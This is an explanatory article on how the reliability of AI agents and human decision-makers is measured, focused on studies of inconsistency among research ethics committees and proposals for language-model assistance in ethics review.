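# Comparing the reliability of AI and human decision-making

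## What does it mean for a decision-maker to be reliable?

A decision-maker is reliable to the extent that other people can depend on its decisions. Doctors, judges and loan officers all make errors, and two people in the same job may decide the same case differently. So may two research ethics committees (called institutional review boards in the US), which must approve research on people before it starts. AI systems have the same failings. A language model, an AI system trained on text that answers written requests, can give two different answers to the same question. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, can complete a task once and fail at it the next time. AI now does much of the work that only people used to do, so hospitals, courts and companies have to judge whether they can depend more on people or on AI. That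 comparison requires definitions, because "reliable" has several meanings and a decision-maker can be reliable in one sense but not in another.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a financial services firm where a customer accidentally sent the same application file to two offices. Staff in both offices worked under the same guidelines, but their quotes were far apart, and the customer went to a competitor. The firm was clearly inconsistent, though one of the quotes may still have been correct. If the employees had doubts about their figures, voicing them would have let a manager take a second look. The cost of a wrong quote can also range from small to ruinous. *Noise* reports that when executives at one organisation estimated the cost of assessing a $100,000 case at $115,000 or $85,000, their estimates added up to billions over a year's assessments.

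A reliable decision-maker may be one that is right, is consistent, knows when it may be wrong, or avoids severe errors. Accuracy measures only the first of these. It is the share of decisions that match a reference answer, which may be a fact that comes to light later or the opinion of experts. Consistency means reaching the same decision when the same case is judged again, whether by the same judge or by another of the same kind. Severity is how much harm an error does, as distinct from how often errors occur.

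Psychologists who build tests use "reliability" to mean only consistency. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines it as the consistency of scores across testing occasions, editions of the test and the raters who mark the answers. A bad test can therefore be highly reliable, because bias can lower a test's validity without changing its reliability, as Lee and Harris (2025) explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*. Classical test theory defines a test taker's "true score" as the average over many imagined repetitions of the test, so an error that recurs every time becomes part of the true score. Lee and Harris also stress that no single kind of repetition is correct, and that investigators must choose what to vary. For decisions, investigators usually choose between testing the same judge on another day and testing a different judge. Even the same judge can be very inconsistent.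 Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

AI researchers often use yet another definition. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) equates reliability with reproducible success over repeated runs. By that definition, an agent that fails a task every time is unreliable, although a test-builder would call it perfectly reliable because its results are consistent.

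### Bias and noise

Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, all leaning one way. Noise is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same case. A bathroom scale that always reads four pounds light is biased and free of noise, in an example from Kahneman and colleagues, while a scale that gives two readings when someone steps on it twice is noisy. A simple equation joins the two. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called it trivial, yet extremely important, in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

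mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments, and the mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. For the proof, each error can be written as the average error b plus a deviation d, so its square is b² + 2bd + d². The deviations average to zero, so averaging over all the judgments removes the middle term and leaves b² plus the average of d².

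Suppose an assessor scores every grant proposal exactly 20 points too high. The bias is 20 and the noise is zero, so the mean squared error is 400. A colleague's scores are right on average but vary around the correct score with a standard deviation of 15, which gives a mean squared error of 225. Measuring only consistency would favor the first assessor, who has the larger mean squared error.

The ranking reverses if somebody discovers the bias. Subtracting 20 from every score makes the consistent assessor right every time, whereas no fixed correction helps the scattered colleague. (Averaging helps: the mean of four independent scores from that colleague has a mean squared error of about 56.) But discovering a bias requires a reference answer, and in much professional work none is available for years, if ever. Noise is easier to study because it can be seen without a reference answer, just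 as, in Kahneman and colleagues' example, the scatter of shots on a target is still visible after the bull's-eye is erased. In what they call a noise audit, several professionals independently judge the same few cases, and the analyst calculates the difference between each pair of judgments as a percentage of the pair's average. Assessments of $600 and $1,000, for example, differ by $400 around an average of $800, which gives a noise index of 50%. Executives at two financial organisations expected an index of 5% to 10%, but the averages were 48% and 60%, and experienced staff did about as badly as everyone else.

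The equation rests on two assumptions. First, because it squares errors, it counts one error of 20 points as much as four errors of 10, and an overestimate as much as an equal underestimate. An insurer may not want to weigh overestimates and underestimates equally, since a high quote loses a customer and a low one can lose money for years. Second, the equation assumes that scatter is unwanted. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and that noise is a problem mainly where an organisation means to speak with one voice. Ethics committees are harder to classify, because their members are there partly to disagree with one another, but an applicant would still like the same proposal to get the same verdict from any committee.

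### Agreement beyond chance

Many decisions are yes or no. For these, the percentage of cases on which two judges agree overstates their consistency, because they would agree on some cases by chance. Suppose two committees each review the same 100 proposals, each approves 80, and they reach the same verdict on 74. Two committees that each approved 80% of proposals at random would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%.

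Kappa is a measure of agreement between two judges after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two committees it is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. A widely used verbal scale labels anything up to 0.20 "slight", though its boundaries are based only on its creators' opinion. The counts are more informative. Both committees approve 67 proposals, both reject 7, and they split on 26. Each committee rejects 20 proposals, 13 of which the other approves.

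When observed agreement and chance agreement are both high, kappa can be low or even negative, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes as the kappa paradox. If the two committees had each approved 50 proposals and still agreed on 74, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.48. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the distortion starts to show at about 60% of cases in one category, and that an alternative statistic, AC1, is much steadier. AC1 calculates chance agreement as twice the approval rate times the rejection rate. On the original counts, this makes chance agreement 0.32 and AC1 about 0.62.

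The same verdicts thus yield 74%, 0.19 or 0.62, depending on how the analyst accounts for chance agreement, and all three figures are correct. The low kappa matters to anyone who cares about rejections, because the committees rarely reject the same cases. But comparing the kappa for people who approve 80% of cases with the kappa for an AI system that approves 50% reveals little unless the counts are also reported. No measure of agreement shows whether the verdicts were right, since two committees can agree perfectly on a wrong one.

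### False alarms and misses

A reference answer lets us sort a reviewer's errors into two kinds. A false positive is a false alarm, such as flagging a sound proposal. A false negative is a miss, such as passing a proposal with a serious flaw. Sensitivity is the share of flawed cases that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that the reviewer passes. The counts below are invented.

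| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Reviewer passes it | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% (16 of 20), a specificity of 90% (162 of 180) and an accuracy of 89% (178 of 200). Passing every proposal would be slightly more accurate, at 90% (180 of 200), but would catch no flaws. The reviewer's flags can also seem less reliable than the sensitivity and specificity suggest, because sound proposals outnumber flawed ones nine to one. In the table, 18 of the 34 flags are false.

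Reviewers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by flagging proposals more or less readily. Suppose a stricter reviewer catches 19 of the 20 flawed proposals but wrongly flags 45 sound ones, which lowers accuracy to 77%. If a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the stricter reviewer's one miss and 45 false alarms add up to 55 units of harm, compared with 58 for the reviewer in the table, so the less accurate reviewer is better. That result depends on how much more harm a miss does than a false alarm, which can't be determined from accuracy data.

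Reviewers can also state how confident they are in each verdict to help users decide which verdicts to check. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches accuracy. About 80% of the verdicts that a well-calibrated reviewer gives with 80% confidence are correct. An overconfident reviewer might claim 90% confidence but be right only 55% of the time. If a user accepted every verdict above 85% confidence without checking, nearly half of the verdicts they accepted from this reviewer would be wrong.

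### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) combine most of these ideas into a four-part definition drawn from long practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means performing steadily when conditions change in ways that should not matter. Predictability means the system's confidence tracks its success, so users can foresee failures. Safety means there is a limit on how bad failures are. The team turned these parts into twelve measures, applied them to 15 AI models, and found that the models' reliability had improved much less than their accuracy.

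Their measure of outcome consistency uses p, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. Each task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, because both are perfectly repeatable. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), by its maximum, 0.25, and subtracting the result from 1. An 80% success rate on a task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, which may look harsh. In another of their examples, an airline's agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five scores 0.04.

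Five runs is a small sample, though. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss should score 0, but it would average 0.2 over five runs because five tosses never split evenly, so small differences between agents at the bottom of this scale mean little.

The team measures robustness by dividing accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal ones, capping the result at 1. The alterations include reworded instructions, a database that returns its fields in a new order, and tools that time out. Irrelevant conditions affect people too. Kahneman and colleagues list mood, the weather and the time since the last meal among those that sway professional judgment.

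Predictability includes both calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures, and Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A well-calibrated agent can still discriminate poorly. Suppose one agent is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Suppose a second agent has the same success rate but reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. It is less well calibrated, since its 95% answers are always right and its 30% answers never are, but a user can tell from its confidence which answers to check. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), reflects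 this advantage. It is 0.21 for the first agent and about 0.03 for the second, where lower is better.

Finally, safety is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. The team leaves safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging it with the other measures could hide a rare catastrophe. That decision is sound, but the safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity breach in 1%, though few employers would be indifferent between them.

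Reliability and accuracy can differ in any agent that makes mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right is also always consistent, and can be certain of everything without being overconfident, but they reply that agents on realistic tasks are far from perfect. Two imperfect agents can be equally accurate and still differ a great deal in reliability. If an agent always fails at the same known tasks, its owner can route those tasks to a person, which isn't possible when the failures are random. Consistency is sometimes undesirable, as in a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users drop or reweight parts of the reliability measure, which is sensible, though it also means that an overall score depends on someone's choice of weights.

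Engineers set a stricter standard. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) define reliability as a system performing its intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, and they argue that a claim of reliability is meaningless until someone has defined failure. They keep the four parts and add recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure) and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time). Rabanser and colleagues concede that their scheme falls short of the engineering definition, because nobody can yet list the conditions a general-purpose agent will meet or agree on everything that counts as a failure. Nobody can do this for most human professionals either. None of the four parts is specific to software, so they can be used to compare AI and human decision-makers.

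### Succeeding every time

A customer who depends on an automated service wants it to work every time. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this with pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a correct answer from many wrong ones, but not tasks such as handling refunds, where the customer needs every attempt to succeed.

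Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts, and we want the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row on a randomly chosen task. If every task carries the same 10% risk of failure and failures are independent, the chance is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the agent always fails at the same 10% of tasks and never at the others, the chance is 90%, however many times it repeats the task. If it never fails at half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the rest, it still averages 90% per attempt, but the chance is 58%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore raises each task's success rate to the power k, the number of attempts, and then averages the results. Averaging first would give 43% for all three agents.

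Actual agents can be much closer to the fixed pattern than to the independent one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran office and customer-service tasks 20 times each. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, and on 47.5% of tasks it succeeded all 20 times. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk of failure, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of tasks.

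Pass^k applies only to repeated attempts at one task. Someone who gives an agent eight different tasks, picked at random, has a 43% chance of eight successes whether the agent fails at random or always on the same tasks, because each new task carries the same 10% risk of failure. Failures that always fall on the same tasks help only users who repeat a task or have learned which tasks not to give the agent.

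For the same reason, repeating runs of the same tasks is no substitute for testing more tasks. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu show that treating all 400 runs as separate evidence gives a standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty in an average) of 0.025. Accounting for there being only 20 tasks raises it to 0.073, nearly three times as large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that researchers too often report an average success rate from only one run, which gives no information about consistency.

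Repeated testing is easy with software, since an agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last. A person who judges the same case twice may remember their earlier answer, a problem that Lee and Harris raise about any test given twice. One alternative, used in the noise audit, is to give the same case to several people. The result combines differences between judges with each judge's own inconsistency, so it is not the human equivalent of five runs of one AI model. It would be closer to compare the group with five different models, or to compare the five runs with one person who judges the case again after long enough to forget their first answer.

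## How is the unreliability of research ethics committees measured?

A research ethics committee judges a study from its written plan. In the UK, it gives one of three opinions: favourable, which lets the study begin; unfavourable, which stops it; or provisional, the most common, which lists the changes or answers the committee wants first. According to *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017), an English committee has up to 18 members, including lay people and people who work in medicine or research, and considers about six studies in a four-hour monthly meeting. The UK has 84 committees, according to the Health Research Authority's *Background think ethics*.

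Later events rarely show whether a committee decided correctly. If it rejects a study, nobody learns whether the study would have hurt anyone. If it approves one and a participant comes to harm, the approval may still have been right, because the participant may have understood and accepted that risk. If nobody comes to harm, the consent form may still have misled people. No later event can settle whether parents should have to sign a form before their baby joins a trial.

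Few researchers have tried to measure outcomes. In *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, Varga (2013) found 19 studies of the committees that approve animal research. The studies covered who sits on the committees and how members decide, but revealed almost nothing about how well the committees protect animals. For research on people, *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), still called for examining whether the boards are effective. Most studies of committees therefore measure consistency, which doesn't require a reference answer.

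### The same proposal at many committees

The simplest design gives several committees the same application, similar to the noise audits that Kahneman and colleagues ran at financial firms. UK health officials began an exercise of this kind, called Shared Ethical Debate, in 2008. The organisers take a real application that has already been reviewed and, with the researchers' permission, send it to around twenty committees. Each committee discusses it at an ordinary meeting and returns its minutes. Trace and Kolstoe analysed exercises 19 and 20 by sorting every comment in the minutes into themes.

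Exercise 19 used a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Fifteen committees raised 130 themes between them, but only eight came up at more than half of the committees. The most common theme, about the trial's objectives and outcomes, came up at 14. Many of the rest concerned the wording of the information sheet. Nine committees gave a provisional opinion and six gave an unfavourable one. Trace and Kolstoe couldn't tell from the minutes why a committee chose one rather than the other.

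Exercise 20 used a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who sleep beside their parents. Twenty committees raised 87 themes. Fifteen committees gave a provisional opinion and five gave an unfavourable one. The five cited safety or the inclusion of vulnerable young mothers, though some committees saw those mothers as a necessary part of the research.

These splits can be expressed as the chance that two committees drawn at random give the same opinion. Trace and Kolstoe don't report this figure, but it can be calculated from their counts. Fifteen committees make 105 pairs. The nine that gave a provisional opinion make 36 pairs that agree, and the six that gave an unfavourable one make 15, so the chance is 51/105, or 0.49. In exercise 20 it is 115/190, or 0.61. The first figure is close to 0.47, the lowest possible when 15 committees split between two opinions (8–7).

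A single proposal can reveal disagreement, but not whether committees can tell good proposals from bad ones. If 15 committees each drew lots to reject 40% of the proposals they received, the most likely split on any one proposal would be nine approvals to six rejections. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, doesn't help because, with only one case, the version for many judges is slightly below zero for any split that isn't unanimous.

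The conditions are also artificial. Committees know that the exercise is a test, and Trace and Kolstoe suspect that this led some to comment too much and others to say surprisingly little. The committees also can't question the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe cite an earlier study in which researchers who attended the meeting were more likely to get a provisional opinion instead of an unfavourable one, so some of the 11 rejections might not have happened in a real review.

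The Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England*, for 2023–24, also records complaints that suitable applications are hard to find, that the exercise is difficult to fit into a busy meeting, and that committees wait too long for the results. Between September and December 2023, the authority tried an online survey instead. A survey is easier to repeat, but it measures individual opinions rather than a committee's decision unless members still meet to discuss the proposal.

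### A covert submission

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, avoided some of these problems by hiding the test. They had designed a real trial, WHEAT, for premature babies who need blood transfusions. Some doctors stop milk feeds during a transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which is safer. The trial would randomly assign babies to one practice or the other to see which led to fewer cases of a gut disease that kills about a third of the babies who get it.

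With the Health Research Authority's help, the team sent the same application to 12 committees whose members didn't know that anyone else was reviewing it. Four committee coordinators noticed the duplicates, and the authority told them about the study in confidence. The researchers attended six of the meetings, were available by telephone for the others and answered letters with standardised replies. They accepted minor changes but defended four features of the design. They had decided beforehand that no approval from the exercise would count.

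Nine committees finally approved the trial and three rejected it. The chance that two of them agree, calculated as before, is 0.59.

All three rejections were over opt-out consent. Staff would give parents an information sheet and explain the trial, and the baby would then take part unless the parents declined. Gale and colleagues argued that doctors already choose between the two feeding practices without asking parents, and that requiring parents to opt in tends to produce a healthier, less representative group of babies. Four committees had no concerns about opt-out consent. Others asked for a written record or a card for parents to keep. One committee first considered it unethical because it put subtle pressure on parents to take part, but accepted it after seeing more evidence. One of the three that refused called it "recruitment without consent". Another reasoned that if parents could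 sign a form to opt out, they could just as easily sign one to opt in, and worried that the opt-out system would suggest to parents that the trial carried no risk.

Gale and colleagues were concerned that the three committees seemed to give less weight to the views of the parents who had helped design the trial. But the researchers were a party to this dispute, and the three committees could have been right even though the other nine disagreed. Either way, the result shows that a trial's approval can depend on which committee receives it.

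The committees also disagreed on smaller matters, such as the two-page information sheet, which the researchers had deliberately kept short. One committee asked them to rewrite it in line with official guidance so that it covered everything relevant, while another found it rather long and complex.

WHEAT also shows how a provisional opinion can hide disagreement. After the first meeting, 11 of the 12 committees had asked for a written response and one had rejected the trial. If those responses count as decisions, the chance that two committees agree is 0.83. That chance fell to 0.59 once the committees had to approve or reject the trial. The Health Research Authority's *Ethics review advisory group minutes* describe decision outcomes as already consistent, but how consistent they are depends on the stage at which they are measured.

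The 12 committees were volunteers. The authority had asked 88, and 61 declined without giving reasons. Committees that agree to a test of their consistency may be more careful than the rest, in which case 0.59 makes committees in general look more reliable than they are. Nobody has checked whether the volunteers were more careful.

### Comparing the reasons

Two committees can reach the same opinion for different reasons, and researchers have to respond to the reasons. Trace and Kolstoe therefore devised a score for each committee, in which a shared theme is one that more than half the committees raised:

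consistency score = shared themes the committee raised / all themes the committee raised

They applied it to both exercises and to the minutes that Gale and colleagues published. The agreement figures in the table are calculated from the final opinions.

| | Committees | Final opinions | Chance that two agree | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise 19 | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 0.49 | 0.23 |
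| Exercise 20 | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| WHEAT | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 0.59 | 0.32 |

Only one committee in the three exercises scored above 0.5, so most of what a typical committee raised did not interest most of the others, even though a committee has only about 45 minutes for each study. Trace and Kolstoe attribute the low average in exercise 19 to its contentious subject, herbal medicine.

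Part of that gap may come from the scoring. Four of the 14 themes counted as shared in exercise 20 came up at exactly half the committees, not more than half. Shared themes make up 33% of everything the committees raised with those four included, and 25% without them. The figure for exercise 19, which had no such borderline themes, is 21%.

A more serious problem is that the score penalizes thoroughness. In exercise 19, the highest-scoring committee raised nine themes, four of them shared, and scored 0.44. The two lowest-scoring committees each raised 35 themes, five of them shared, and scored 0.14, even though they had noticed more of the shared concerns. Only eight themes were shared, so no committee that raised 35 could have scored above 0.23.

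If a committee with four shared themes out of eight also spots a dangerous error in a drug dose that every other committee missed, its score falls from 0.50 to 0.44. A committee far from the others might need training or mentoring, as Trace and Kolstoe suggest, but somebody should first read what it found.

The score also doesn't reflect what a committee thinks about a theme, because Trace and Kolstoe counted positive, neutral and negative comments alike. All 12 WHEAT committees mentioned opt-out consent, so it counts as the most widely shared theme in that exercise, even though they split nine to three on it. The score measures whether committees talk about the same things, which helps show how they spend their time, but it can't replace a comparison of their verdicts.

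### More proposals, fewer committees

Testing whether committees can distinguish between proposals requires more than one proposal. *Consistency in research ethics committee decision-making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) compared decisions on 18 applications, each reviewed by three committees in the same English health authority. The three committees agreed on 11 applications and disagreed on seven. If every disagreement was two against one, pairs of committees agreed about 74% of the time, which is better than in the single-proposal exercises. Kappa was 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.73. That range runs from slightly worse than chance to quite good agreement, so 18 applications are too few to show how reliable the committees were. The researchers also chose the applications deliberately rather than at random, which makes it hard to say how consistent committees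 would be on the applications they usually review.

A larger study, of animal research, found lower reliability. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, asked each of 50 US committees for the three animal behaviour proposals it had reviewed most recently, then sent each of the 150 proposals to a second committee. The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a proposal, the other usually approved it. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a report on the study in the journal *Animal Welfare*, notes that agreement was no better than chance whether the procedures were mild or severe.

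The second committees were harsher than the first, perhaps because they had no colleague waiting for permission to start work. But harshness alone is a bias, and if the second committees had marked every proposal down by the same amount, they would still have ranked the proposals in the same order as the first committees. Plous and Herzog concluded that harshness didn't fully explain the result. According to Varga, the committees also disagreed about almost every specific aspect of the proposals that they rated. The exception was how much pain to expect, the only aspect with detailed criteria. This is some evidence that clear criteria reduce noise, at least on a question as concrete as pain.

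Studies run at many sites have provided further comparisons by accident, because each hospital's own board had to approve the same plan. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes how 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs handled the same observational study. One site exempted it from review, 31 gave it a faster "expedited" review, ten required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement Research Study* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports similar but milder variation across 14 boards. Twelve used expedited review and two held a full meeting, while 11 sites required documented consent.

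*Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval for international multicenter clinical studies* (2024) describes a more recent case, PARITY, a clinical study in lower- and middle-income countries. Of 60 boards, 44 would waive individual consent and 16 would not. Some of this variation presumably comes from differences in national law. Boards at participating sites allowed a waiver in 82% of cases, compared with 47% at sites that didn't take part. Most multisite studies can report only on sites that joined, so they may miss the strictest boards and underestimate disagreement.

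None of these designs gives one committee the same proposal twice, so, like the noise audits, they can't separate lasting differences between committees from inconsistency within each one. That inconsistency might depend on who attended that day or how late in the meeting the proposal came up.

### Testing committees against a known answer

Agreement among committees doesn't protect anyone if they all miss the same danger. A researcher can test for this by deliberately writing a danger into a proposal and checking whether committees notice it, which gives a known correct answer that ordinary reviews lack.

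In 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three proposals to 32 US boards at major universities, 22 of which took part. Each proposal raised serious ethical issues and had a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs, according to the summary in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms, but they didn't consistently identify what was wrong with them.

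The chair of one participating board disputed the reference answer, arguing that judging scientific design was not a board's responsibility. If so, approving a badly designed study on ethical grounds was not an error. UK committees could not make this argument today, since the Health Research Authority's *Ethics review form* includes a question about whether the design and planned statistics can answer the research question. All three proposals in the study were also flawed, so a board that objected to everything would have had a perfect record. A better test would include some sound proposals and count false alarms as well.

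Another approach is to have experts reread proposals that boards have already approved. According to the National Academies, a US advisory committee on radiation experiments did this with 125 studies in the 1990s. Two people rated each file from 1 (no ethical concerns) to 5 (serious concerns). They gave 14% of the studies a 4 or 5, and all of these carried more than minimal risk. These ratings are only second opinions, though, and Plous and Herzog's results suggest that second opinions can be harsher than first ones.

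Sometimes the rules partly determine the correct decision. US boards may approve a study that offers a child no direct benefit only if its risk is minimal or a minor increase over minimal. Federal regulations define minimal risk as the risk people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) telephoned 188 board chairs and asked them to classify procedures on healthy 11-year-olds. The chairs could also answer "don't know", so the rows don't add up to 100%.

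| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood sample | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

The blood sample was the only procedure that a majority of chairs rated as minimal risk. For the allergy test, the chance that two chairs picked the same answer was only about 31%. For the drug study, the chairs knew the exact risk. Shah and colleagues point out that a rush-hour car trip carries about the same risk of death for a child, yet most chairs considered the study too dangerous to approve without a direct benefit. Some chairs may have felt that a risk taken for research is worse than the same risk taken on a family errand. That is a reasonable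 moral position, but the federal definition doesn't make that distinction.

The official answer was clearer on payment. Government guidance tells boards not to count it as a benefit of taking part, but 10% of chairs said they would count it as a direct benefit. The chairs answered individually by telephone, with no definition in front of them and no colleagues to correct them, so the survey probably overstates the errors of full boards.

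A committee's changes can also harm the people it is trying to protect. In Green and colleagues' study, 12 sites asked for changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. Other changes may not help. The National Academies describe a survey of research that boards at 61 institutions reviewed in 1974–75. The boards often altered consent forms, but on average the new versions were no more readable or complete. The number of changes a committee demands is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects participants.

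### How much disagreement is acceptable?

Some variation between committees may be legitimate. A community with a history of abuse by researchers might reasonably want stricter consent rules than its neighbours. McWhirter and Eckstein, who have presented the Shared Ethical Debate method in Australia, call ethics decisions inherently subjective and accept that committees can justifiably disagree about a proposal. Trace and Kolstoe also expect some inconsistency from any process that depends on discussion.

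Local values are a poor explanation for the differences found so far. The three committees in Angell and colleagues' study served the same health authority and still disagreed on seven of 18 applications. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem* (2007) examined 54 letters from three committees on 18 applications. Informed consent was the most common subject and community considerations were the least common. In the UK, one committee's approval also covers a study across the whole health service. WHEAT would have recruited about 4,500 babies in units all over the country, so there was no particular reason to apply the values of the place where a committee met. Local values are a more plausible explanation for PARITY, where boards answered to different countries.

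A better defence of the WHEAT committees is that opt-out consent is a hard moral question on which thoughtful people differ. This is true, and forcing committees to agree could make them all wrong together. But it doesn't excuse disagreement about whether payment counts as a benefit, or whether a urine sample falls under the law on human tissue, which should not depend on the committee. Trace and Kolstoe discuss other scholars' proposal that authorities should aim only for "code-consistency", meaning that committees apply agreed rules in the same way, because deeper ethical questions may be too difficult for them to address. They agree that this kind of consistency is easier to achieve, but reply that new research keeps raising ethical problems that no code has settled, and that committees can't avoid dealing with them.

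Even reasonable disagreement between committees can put future participants at a disadvantage. Gale and colleagues advise researchers who think an unfavourable opinion is unjustified to resubmit to another committee, as official guidance allows. If the 12 WHEAT committees were the only ones available, a team would have a 25% chance of rejection at the first. After one rejection, two of the remaining 11 committees would also say no, so the chance of two rejections in a row is about 4.5%, assuming that the second committee ignores the first one's verdict. Future participants can't counter this by appealing to a stricter committee, because they don't know that the proposal exists. As disagreement between committees increases, the lenient ones therefore have more influence over which studies go ahead.

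The UK sends each study to a single committee, which saves time but, as Gale and colleagues observe, largely hides the system's inconsistency. Single review still has appeal elsewhere. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* (2026), only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site, though there was no agreement on a replacement.

Committee members have little chance to notice the problem. One US hospital board in the National Academies' summaries was unanimous in 97% of its decisions, and a member of such a board could easily conclude that the right answer was usually obvious. Gale and colleagues urged the Health Research Authority to create a searchable collection of past decisions. Committees could still depart from an earlier ruling on opt-out consent, but they would know they were doing so and could explain why.

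## Can AI review research proposals more reliably than a committee?

Several teams have tested whether language models can find ethical problems in research proposals. In the best result so far, a system found 94% of the rule violations that experts had marked in 100 real files. Nobody knows whether a committee would have done better, because no committee reviewed those files. Most people who propose using AI in ethics review want humans to make the decision, so the tests cover the work that comes before it, such as reading the documents, noticing problems and recalling the rules.

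### A model for each committee

In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) propose building a separate language model for each committee. Like Gale and colleagues, they complain that committees have no searchable record of their past decisions. Developers would start with a general-purpose model, perhaps one the institution can run on its own computers to keep applications confidential. They would then train it further, first on regulations and the research ethics literature, then on the committee's own policies, letters and past decisions. The model could also look up these documents as it wrote, so members could see which rule or precedent it had used.

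The model would screen new applications for missing information and suggest whether each one needs a full meeting. It would also write a preliminary report with a tentative assessment of risks and benefits. During the meeting, members could use it to find precedents and guidelines. It would compare the committee's draft decision with earlier ones and flag any departure, which members could then justify or reconsider. People would still make all difficult judgments and final decisions.

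The consistency check could help a committee agree with its own past decisions, but not with other committees. Porsdam Mann and colleagues concede this for social research, where risks such as damage to a participant's reputation are hard to quantify. The same problem could arise in medicine. A model trained on the decisions of the three committees that rejected the WHEAT trial would presumably classify opt-out consent as unacceptable, and one trained on the decisions of the other nine would classify it as acceptable. A researcher's chances would still depend on which committee received the application.

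Porsdam Mann and colleagues also offer training on local decisions as a reply to the objection that a general-purpose model can't know local conditions. This is a good reply where the missing knowledge is factual, such as a state law or a hospital's policy on storing data, but a weaker one where the local difference is a matter of judgment. Grohmann, who heads a research ethics committee in Austria, points out in *EthicAlly* (2025) that a model trained on a biased committee's decisions would inherit its bias, for example against interview-based research. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that this could happen and recommend bias testing and regular audits. But their audits would compare the model's decisions with the committee's own final decisions and use the differences to retrain the model. If the model flagged a real danger that the committee had wrongly dismissed, retraining could teach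 it not to flag that danger again.

Two further objections are that committee members may defer to the model too readily, and that they may lose their skill in moral reasoning if they think the AI has already done the hard part. Proposed safeguards include training members to question the output, attaching reminders that it can be wrong, and setting rules for when human judgment takes precedence. These measures may not be enough, since people often accept AI errors even when they are supposed to be checking for them. Committees also have little time for each study, and if members start from the model's preliminary report, they may never discuss a danger that the report omits.

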